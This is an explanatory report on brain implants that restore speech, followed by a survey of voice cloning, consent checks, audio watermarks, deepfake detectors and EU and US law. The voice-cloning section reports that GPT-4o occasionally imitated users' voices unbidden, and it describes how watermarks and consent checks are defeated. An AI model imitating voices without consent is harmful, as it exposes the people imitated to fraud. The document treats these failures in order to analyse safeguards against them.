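Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, turned Harrell's brain activity directly into a voice. In 2023 surgeons had placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. The process has three steps:

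1. Each electrode picks up tiny voltages from nearby neurons. Software counts the spikes in the signal and measures its power.
2. A neural network uses these measurements to estimate the features of the sound he is trying to make, such as its pitch.
3. A vocoder turns the features into audio, which a loudspeaker plays immediately.

To train the network, the team asked Harrell to try to say sentences shown on a screen. They knew the words but not the timing, and he could no longer produce clear speech for the network to learn from. In Roseville Today's *Instant voice from thought*, Wairagkar said the main barrier was not knowing exactly when and how a person is trying to speak. A developer can fill such a gap by generating audio of each sentence with text-to-speech software and fitting it to the timing of the brain activity.

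Harrell heard the synthetic speech after a delay of 25 milliseconds, according to UC Davis, the team's university. People hear their own voices about as quickly. The review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* gives a delay of under 10 milliseconds, which probably covers the computation but not the playback. It also reports that the system largely stayed silent when he coughed or people talked nearby.

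He could raise his pitch to ask a question, and sing short melodies. Naddaf (2025) reports that the system also detected which word he was stressing, whereas earlier interfaces produced only flat speech. Stress matters because it can change a sentence's meaning. "I didn't ask for tea" can suggest that someone else asked for it if the stress is on "I", or that the speaker asked for something else if it is on "tea".

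### How much listeners understood

Listeners who heard a recording and chose among six sentences were right every time. When they wrote down what they heard, the word error rate was 43.75% (Krywko, 2025, *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech*). Without the device, listeners understood 4% of Harrell's words.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a listener has an independent 56% chance of recognising each word in an eight-word sentence. The listener then has a 99.9% chance of recognising at least one word, which is enough to choose among six sentences that have no words in common, but only a 1% chance of recognising all eight. Sergey Stavisky, a senior author on the study, told Krywko that the system was a proof of concept and not ready for open-ended conversation.

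In November 2026 the team announced a large improvement, with a reanalysis raising the share of intelligible words to 94%, according to Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing*. Under the same assumptions, a listener would understand a whole eight-word sentence about 61% of the time. A second participant, a 58-year-old trained singer with ALS, sang a musical scale. Cindy Chestek, an engineer at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the work, called the system good enough for real communication, according to Estado de Minas' *Implantes cerebrais abrem uma nova possibilidade para pacientes com ELA* (2026).

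Experts still want real-time tests. In a reanalysis of old recordings, the user can't hear the new output and adjust to it, so live performance could be better or worse. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) similarly calls for separate evidence on whether a system generates audio, whether people understand the audio and whether the user can use the system to converse.

### A streaming voice for a woman with paralysis

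Littlejohn and colleagues (2025), in *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, used an array on the surface of the brain instead of electrodes that penetrate it. As the participant silently tried to speak, the system decoded her brain signals in 80-millisecond steps and produced speech in a voice resembling hers before her injury.

The review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives the speed as 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and 90.9 words per minute with a set of 50 phrases. The sound began 1.12 seconds after the system detected an attempt to speak. At 47.5 words per minute, a word takes about 1.26 seconds, so the voice was nearly a word behind her.

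The table compares both systems with the one that Harrell uses every day, which first produces text and then reads it aloud.

| | Direct voice (Wairagkar) | Streaming voice (Littlejohn) | Text read aloud (Card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Harrell | Woman with paralysis | Harrell |
| Electrodes | In the brain | On its surface | In the brain |
| Vocabulary | No fixed list | 1,024 words | More than 125,000 words |
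| Delay | About 0.025 seconds | About 1.1 seconds to the first sound | Typically 1.8 seconds after the sentence, before any audio |

A system with no fixed vocabulary can produce new words and interjections, but decoding is harder because it can't use a word list to correct unclear sounds. Littlejohn's test sentences had each appeared about seven times, on average, in the training data, so the test is weak evidence about sentences the participant had never practised. The system could detect speech and decode continuously without a cue, but the team showed this only on recorded data.

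Stavisky compares the text system to text messaging and direct voice to a phone call. With direct voice, a user can interrupt, and other people are less likely to talk over the user by accident. None of these systems is as fast as ordinary conversation, which runs at about 120 to 150 words per minute according to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*.

### When a language model chooses the words

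Harrell's text system estimates the probability of each phoneme every 80 milliseconds. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words. This corrects many errors, but it can also replace an unusual word he meant with a common one. The system can then read the text aloud in a voice built to sound like his before he had ALS.

Suppose he tries to say "Call Dan". The brain signals fit "Dan" three times as well as "Dad", but the language model rates "Dad" nine times as likely in this context. Combining the two makes "Dad" three times as likely as "Dan", so the screen shows "Call Dad". If he had meant "Dad" and the signals had wrongly favoured "Dan" by the same amount, the model would have corrected the mistake. Such corrections improve average accuracy because people usually say likely things. The errors they cause are mainly in rare names and surprising remarks, which listeners often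 can't guess.

The errors can also be fluent. Harrell rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" mostly correct, but a listener could not tell which part was wrong. An error in direct voice is more likely to sound garbled, which prompts the listener to ask again. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, warn that strong language models can produce fluent text that has little support from the brain signals and hides what the user meant.

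Harrell's main protection is that he sees the text and decides whether to play it. He can replace wrong words, and did so in 23,566 sentences, changing 12.7% of their words. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he estimates that when he tries to make a sentence completely right, he succeeds only 30% to 40% of the time. The software suggests replacements that suit the context, so they may not include an unexpected word. He can spell that word out, but this takes longer.

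The language model also receives Harrell's recent sentences as context. This should help with short remarks, which he says the system decodes less well, but it could cause errors when he changes the subject.

Checking the words makes it harder to keep up with conversation. Harrell sometimes turns off sentence rating so that he can talk quickly in an emergency. Direct voice allows no check, because the listener hears each sound as the user makes it. Ideally, the user could choose direct voice for conversation and checked text for a medical decision or a contract.

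### Attempted, silent and imagined speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for many people with ALS. Harrell gradually stopped making sounds and only moved his face, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. In tests with prompted sentences, however, the text system was 96.5% accurate when he spoke silently, compared with above 99% when he vocalised.

Imagined speech would require even less effort. The company Paradromics is testing an implant with more than 400 electrodes in a 68-year-old Michigan woman, who has produced sentences without moving her lips. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that researchers can tell from her brain signals whether she is attempting, imagining or listening to speech. These findings are preliminary and have not passed peer review.

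A system that decodes imagined speech has to separate words the user wants to say aloud from words the user is thinking privately. Distinguishing imagined speech from attempted speech doesn't solve this, because the message and the private thought are both imagined. Harrell's system has a privacy mode, but it only stops the software from saving data. Users of an imagined-speech decoder would also need a dependable way to switch the voice on and off.

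### Signals that drift from day to day

The same attempted word doesn't produce exactly the same measurements every day, because electrodes can shift slightly, tissue grows around them, and the activity of the neurons changes. This change in the data, called distribution shift, can make a working decoder unreliable within days.

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when a user tries to say P and 10 times a second for B, and the decoder's dividing line is 15. If the electrode moves and detects only 70% of the spikes, the counts fall to 14 and 7, and the decoder labels every P as a B. Software can correct this by subtracting the recent average from each count and dividing by the recent spread. On the first day the average is 15 and the spread is 5, so the two counts become +1 and −1. After the electrode moves, the average is 10.5 and the spread is 3.5, which again gives +1 and −1.

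Rescaling doesn't help if the electrode starts picking up a different neuron that responds more to B, so Card and colleagues also retrained the decoder in the background while Harrell used it. After five or six new sentences, the software began learning an adjustment for that day, mixing the new data with sentences from earlier days. It held back about a third of the new sentences for testing and kept an update only if it improved accuracy on test sentences. When the team fixed a major bug in this process on day 412 after the operation, everyday accuracy rose immediately, which suggests that the decoder depends heavily on recalibration.

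The underlying signals were fairly stable. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect neurons firing after 19 months. On three of the four arrays, the pattern of speech activity across electrodes changed over time but remained recognisable. The similarity between patterns on different days stayed above 0.6, even when the days were more than 18 months apart, on a measure where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one.

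### How long performance has lasted

By day 678, Harrell had used the text system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of them correct at first, corrected another 12.9%, and called 26.1% mostly correct. The remaining 14,000 or so were wrong. In the latest prompted tests, word accuracy was 99.2%. His everyday sentences averaged 10.7 words, so at that accuracy about 92% of them would have been completely correct if errors were independent.

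The team introduced its most accurate decoder only around day 600, so older versions produced most of these sentences. Fast, silent speech and long utterances also lowered the figure. Only Harrell knows what he meant to say, so nobody else can check his ratings, which limits any everyday test of the first part of the specification.

These results show that a text decoder can last nearly two years, but not that a direct voice decoder can. Other implants have lasted longer with simpler tasks. A woman with ALS in the Netherlands used one that detected brain "clicks" for about seven years, and for more than three it was her only means of communication. She stopped using it at home in 2023 after its performance declined, according to Impact Lab's *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). Her doctors found no technical fault, but scans showed that her brain was shrinking. Recalibration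 can adjust for changes in a signal but can't restore one that the disease has destroyed.

### What keeps the devices in trials

Some of the remaining barriers are engineering problems, while others depend on regulators, insurers and carers.

| Barrier | Present position | Mainly technical? |
|---|---|---|
| Wires through the skin | Harrell's implant needs them; Paradromics is testing one that transmits wirelessly from the chest | Yes |
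| Size | Harrell's system uses several computers on a cart and works only at home | Yes |
| Brain surgery | The first Paradromics operation took four hours | Partly |
| Help at home | Trained carers spend about 20 minutes a day setting up Harrell's system | Partly |
| Approval | Harrell's system remains limited to research in the United States | No, though regulators need technical evidence |
| Price | Paradromics' early estimate is $150,000 to $250,000 per device | Partly |

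China approved the first commercially available invasive device of this kind in 2026, according to The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. Neuralink, the best-known American developer, had implanted its device in at least 21 people by June but had no commercial approval.

Users also need more than a voice. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he needed to control a computer mouse to work independently. The same electrodes now let him control the mouse, and he works full time.

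### What one or two people can show

A single participant is enough to show that a system like this can work. Harrell's improvement from about 7 to 56 words per minute can be credited to the system without a control group, because the gain was so large and his speech was not going to recover on its own. Thousands of hours of use also show precisely how well the text system works for him.

These results don't show how many other people the device would help. If a device works for everyone in a group of k people, its true success rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/k), at 95% confidence. This is 5% for one person, 22% for two and 74% for ten. More hours from the same user don't change these figures. Harrell may also be an unusually good case, because he is highly motivated and has trained carers and a research team that kept improving his software.

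The wider evidence is also thin. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found only 15 studies of implants that penetrate the brain, covering 29 cases, and many of those involved controlling a cursor rather than producing speech. The evidence justifies larger trials and continued access to the implants for people already in trials, but not promising new patients that the device will work for them.

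Paradromics and its partner hospitals plan to recruit up to 10 people. If the device worked for all of them, the evidence of benefit would be much stronger, but a trial of that size would still have about a 90% chance of missing a complication that affects one patient in a hundred.

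## Voice cloning and the rule that a speaker must consent

Synthetic speech can match its text word for word and still use the voice of someone who never agreed to it. In August 2024, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* that GPT-4o, a model people can talk to aloud, had occasionally and unintentionally imitated the user's voice during testing. In one example, described in The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the user's.

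The model broke a simple specification, that a system should speak only in voices whose owners have agreed. No test of the audio alone can check for consent, because a man who clones his own voice and a stranger who clones it without asking could produce identical recordings. Developers therefore have to restrict the system to voices they already have permission to use, or check consent when a customer creates a new one.

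### Restricting a model to approved voices

OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to use only a few preset voices, which it had made with voice actors, and trained the model on example answers in those voices. It also added a separate classifier that compares the model's audio with the chosen preset voice during generation and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, so it caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. Both figures depend on which conversations were tested. If the classifier caught all of 300 wrong voices in a test, it could still miss 1% of wrong voices in use. If half the English test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that it also stopped about 4% of the normal conversations. Unintended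 imitation was rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber real ones in everyday use. OpenAI acknowledged that the check might disconnect more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

These results are for a 2024 product, and a new model or set of voices needs its own test. But a preset list is a straightforward way to meet the specification, because a company can get each owner's consent once and then compare the output with a handful of known voices. A cloning service can't rely on one, because its customers supply the voices.

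### How a short recording becomes a voice

In one common design, a neural network called a speaker encoder converts a few seconds of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes the voice and is largely independent of the words spoken. Training makes the lists more similar for recordings of the same person and less similar for recordings of different people. The speech model takes the list and the text as input, and the list determines whose voice it produces.

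Software can compare two voices by the angle between their lists. Suppose the encoder uses only two numbers, and a preset voice is (0.8, 0.6). A new recording of the same actor gives (0.6, 0.8), and a recording of a user gives (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products:

- Preset and actor: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.
- Preset and user: 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80.

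A check that required a similarity of at least 0.9 would accept the actor and block the imitation of the user.

Systems that generate speech token by token continue from the tokens of the recording, and the most likely continuation is in the same voice. This may be why GPT-4o imitated its users, whose speech was part of the audio it was continuing, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

Neither design checks whether the speaker has consented. The function that gives Casey Harrell a voice like the one he had before ALS can also let a fraudster imitate the voice of somebody's daughter.

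### Consent checks in commercial products

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a study of six voice-cloning products. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, states that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), researchers could easily use those four products to clone a voice from publicly accessible audio.

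| Product | What the customer had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | No technical barrier |
| Resemble AI | Record audio in real time | Researchers easily got round it |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Better, but not secure |

NBC Miami calls Descript's consent check "somewhat effective", but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that people could easily bypass it. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account, so they might have had trouble tracing a customer who misused a voice.

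The study was small. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves, and that some didn't reply. The companies may also have changed their products since. Still, a single successful clone shows that a checkbox can't stop someone who is willing to lie.

A stronger check would have the customer read an unpredictable sentence aloud as soon as it appears, then compare their voice with the uploaded recording. This would stop most casual misuse, but it would also exclude people who can no longer speak and want to rebuild their voices from old recordings. They need another route, such as having a hospital confirm their identity and wishes.

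### What is known about voice fraud

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which criminals used a synthetic imitation of a chief executive's voice to get an employee to transfer $243,000. Reliable totals for such fraud are hard to find, because victims often can't tell whether the caller used a clone, a recording or mimicry, and many never report the crime. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received reports of about $2.95 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2024, but that figure covers every kind of impersonation, including text messages and emails.

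Other evidence comes largely from companies that sell fraud protection. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, which makes fraud-detection tools, told Axios that the pace of these scams and the believability of the voices had fundamentally changed. An identity-checking company counted four times as many deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images) in fraud in 2024 as in 2023, but that count isn't limited to voices. Cloned-voice fraud is real and probably growing, but the evidence doesn't show how much money victims lose.

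### How audio watermarks work

An audio watermark is a faint signal that people can't hear but software can detect. It can show that a recording is synthetic and sometimes which system made it. A simple watermark adds a secret pattern to the sound. Let xᵢ be the loudspeaker position at moment i, pᵢ a secret sequence of +1s and −1s, and a the strength of the mark. The marked audio is yᵢ = xᵢ + a·pᵢ. The detector multiplies each value by the pattern and takes the average:

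mean of yᵢpᵢ = a + mean of xᵢpᵢ.

The speech is unrelated to the pattern, so the last term is close to zero. Its typical size is σ/√n, where n is the number of audio values and σ is their typical loudness. Suppose the mark's size, a, is 1% of σ and the audio has 16,000 values a second. After one second the last term is typically 0.8% of σ, which nearly hides the mark. After ten seconds it is typically 0.25% of σ, a quarter of the mark's size, so longer recordings are easier to check.

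Newer watermarks use neural networks. In AudioSeal, one network adds the mark and another learns to detect it. WavMark uses a single network, which runs forwards to add the mark and backwards to read it. During training, the developers compress the audio, filter it or add noise to it between adding the mark and reading it, which favours marks that survive those particular changes.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as 16 bits that identify the generator. Unmarked audio matches each bit half the time by chance. If the detector requires at least 14 matches out of 16, it wrongly flags about 0.2% of unmarked recordings. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more unmarked recordings.

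### Whether watermarks survive

In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and several new watermarks on 1,000 recordings of up to ten seconds. The table gives the share of marked recordings that each detector found when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked ones, so guessing would score about 1%. The last column shows the new watermark that withstood the widest range of changes.

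| Change to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Strong MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Simulated room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| Four neural codecs | 1% to 2% | 0% to 2% | 63% to 84% |

MP3 compression did not damage the two established watermarks, but four of the neural codecs made them undetectable. These codecs rebuild the sound from a very compact description, which leaves out most of what a listener wouldn't miss. Some people will use them just to save bandwidth and may remove a watermark without meaning to.

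To address this, Juvela included two such codecs in training, so the watermark had to become part of the information they preserve. It then survived fairly well even with codecs not used in training, but it was much weaker against echo. In a listening test with 26 people, the marked audio sounded about as good as the original.

Studies disagree on whether the AudioSeal watermark survives Opus, a codec common in internet calls. AudioSeal survived in all of Juvela's tests, but *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) reports that it failed completely. Different compression settings may explain this. *VoxWatermark* (2026) notes the lack of an open, systematic benchmark for watermark detection, which makes such disagreements hard to settle.

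A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) put synthetic speech through neural codecs repeatedly. After eight passes through one codec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82.3% of the watermarked recordings, but also 75.3% of the unmarked ones. The study's own watermark, which the speech model adds as it generates the audio, was still detectable in 80.7% of recordings after eight passes through a different codec, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Adding the watermark during generation therefore looks promising, though so far the evidence comes from the watermark's developers.

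Re-recording is also common, such as when somebody plays a voice message to a friend's phone. Wen and colleagues played watermarked audio through loudspeakers and recorded it again. From half a metre away, only WavMark and one other of the nine watermarks remained readable. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most gave nearly random bits. They used only five recordings per watermark, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop from almost perfect to almost random is unlikely to be chance.

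They also tested whether an attacker who did not know how the watermark worked could remove it. None of the nine watermarks withstood all 22 kinds of alteration, and some successful attacks left the audio sounding good. Failing to detect a watermark is therefore poor evidence that a recording is real, although detecting one is good evidence that it is synthetic, provided that false alarms are rare.

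### Detectors outside the laboratory

A deepfake detector looks for traces that speech synthesis leaves by accident, so it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Many detectors score almost perfectly on academic collections of real and synthetic speech. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on recordings that people had found online in 2024 and flagged as possible fakes. The collection contains 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages.

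The detectors were measured by AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | AUC on academic data | AUC on 2024 recordings | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
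| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

All three detectors fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is distribution shift, since the academic data contained older kinds of synthesis and cleaner, less varied speech. The 2024 recordings were also unusually hard, because people tended to submit ones they couldn't judge themselves. The detectors recovered much of their accuracy when the team trained them further on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. But the test recordings came from the same year and sources as the new training recordings, so the recovery doesn't show how well the detectors would handle newer synthetic voices.

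The best commercial detector had an accuracy of 89% and caught 84% of the fakes. Those figures may be too high, because commercial detectors helped to label some of the recordings they were tested on. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Newer synthesis probably makes the task harder. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that no existing benchmark, including this one, contained audio from the latest speech models of 2024 and 2025. Most research also uses complete recordings of neutral, read speech, but a bank has to judge an emotional caller during the call.

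### Screening a million calls

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a telephone company screens a million calls with a detector that catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls.

| Fake calls | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
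| 10,000 | 8,400 | 1,600 | 9,900 | 46% |

With 1,000 fakes, about 12 of every 13 alarms are false. The company couldn't reasonably cut off every flagged call, but it could show a warning or pass the call to a slower check.

The example assumes a lower false alarm rate than the published results for the best commercial detector, which imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of real recordings. At that rate, the detector would raise about 70,000 false alarms, and only 1 alarm in 84 would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more fakes.

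Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag some legitimate calls, such as Harrell phoning his bank with his synthetic voice, because it does not detect whether the speaker consented. A bank that blocked every synthetic voice would shut out customers who have no other voice.

### The law in December 2026

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can identify it as artificial. The Act does not require the speaker's permission. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems new to the market had to comply from August 2, 2026, while a package of amendments gave those already on the market until December 2. Both dates have passed, and regulators can now enforce the duties, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna point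 out.

A person or organisation that uses such a system to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The deadline for this duty was not extended, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. However, a company could mark a cloned voice and its customer could label it as required without either asking for the speaker's consent. The speaker would have to rely on other laws, such as those on personal data.

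In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. The code generally calls for more than one layer of marking, but a company may use a single technique if it can prove that the technique is equally robust and reliable. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* reports that the code made forensic detection optional because it isn't yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. The evidence from Deepfake-Eval-2024 supports that judgment. The code also sets a deadline of February 2, 2027, for making marks interoperable, which matters because listeners can't be expected to try a different detector for every company.

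In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act bans most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed beforehand, and it lets recipients sue for at least $500 a call. The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of the Act. The Act also requires the recipient's consent but not the speaker's, so it doesn't protect people whose voices are cloned.

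Some state laws protect people against unauthorised use of their voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, does this and can also apply to tools whose main purpose is to make such imitations. Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, thinks some cloning companies may already be breaking Section 5 of the federal FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. This is a legal opinion, not a court's finding.

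### Withholding cloning, and models that nobody controls

The argument for withholding voice cloning is that one careless release can harm many people who never used the product, and no safeguard added later is dependable. OpenAI acted on this view with Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech. It announced the tool in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners. One partner used it to restore a young patient's voice from a video she had made for a school project. People also use cloning to correct a word in a recorded narration or to dub their own videos into other languages. A general ban would prevent all these uses, even when the speaker had consented.

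The benefit of withholding a product depends on what else is available. Suppose nine in ten fraudsters would switch to another tool. Withholding the product would then prevent at most a tenth of the fraud it would have enabled, while every honest customer would lose it or have to switch too. The case for withholding was stronger when few good alternatives existed, but Juvela notes that open models have since made cloning accessible to any software engineer.

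Anyone can download and run an open model. Its developer can't see who uses it, require a consent statement or close an account. If a separate program adds the watermark, users can leave that program out. A watermark that the model learns as part of speech generation is harder to leave out. The European code is open to model developers as well as to companies that sell finished services, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). But people can modify a model they have downloaded, and copies without a mark will stay in circulation.

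Gedye accepts that open models complicate matters but still wants American companies to improve their checks. She is right, because many people who would misuse a convenient website won't install and run a model themselves, and a company that verifies its customers can help the police trace those who misuse its service. A consent check with a separate route for patients would inconvenience honest users only slightly, so it is a better policy than withholding cloning or relying on a checkbox.

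Consent checks can't stop a determined fraudster with an open model, so banks and families also need protection that doesn't depend on recognising a fake. A bank can end a suspicious call and ring the customer back on the number it already has, and a parent can do the same when a child seems to be calling for money. Calling back works even if the clone is perfect, provided the criminal doesn't also control the phone being called.
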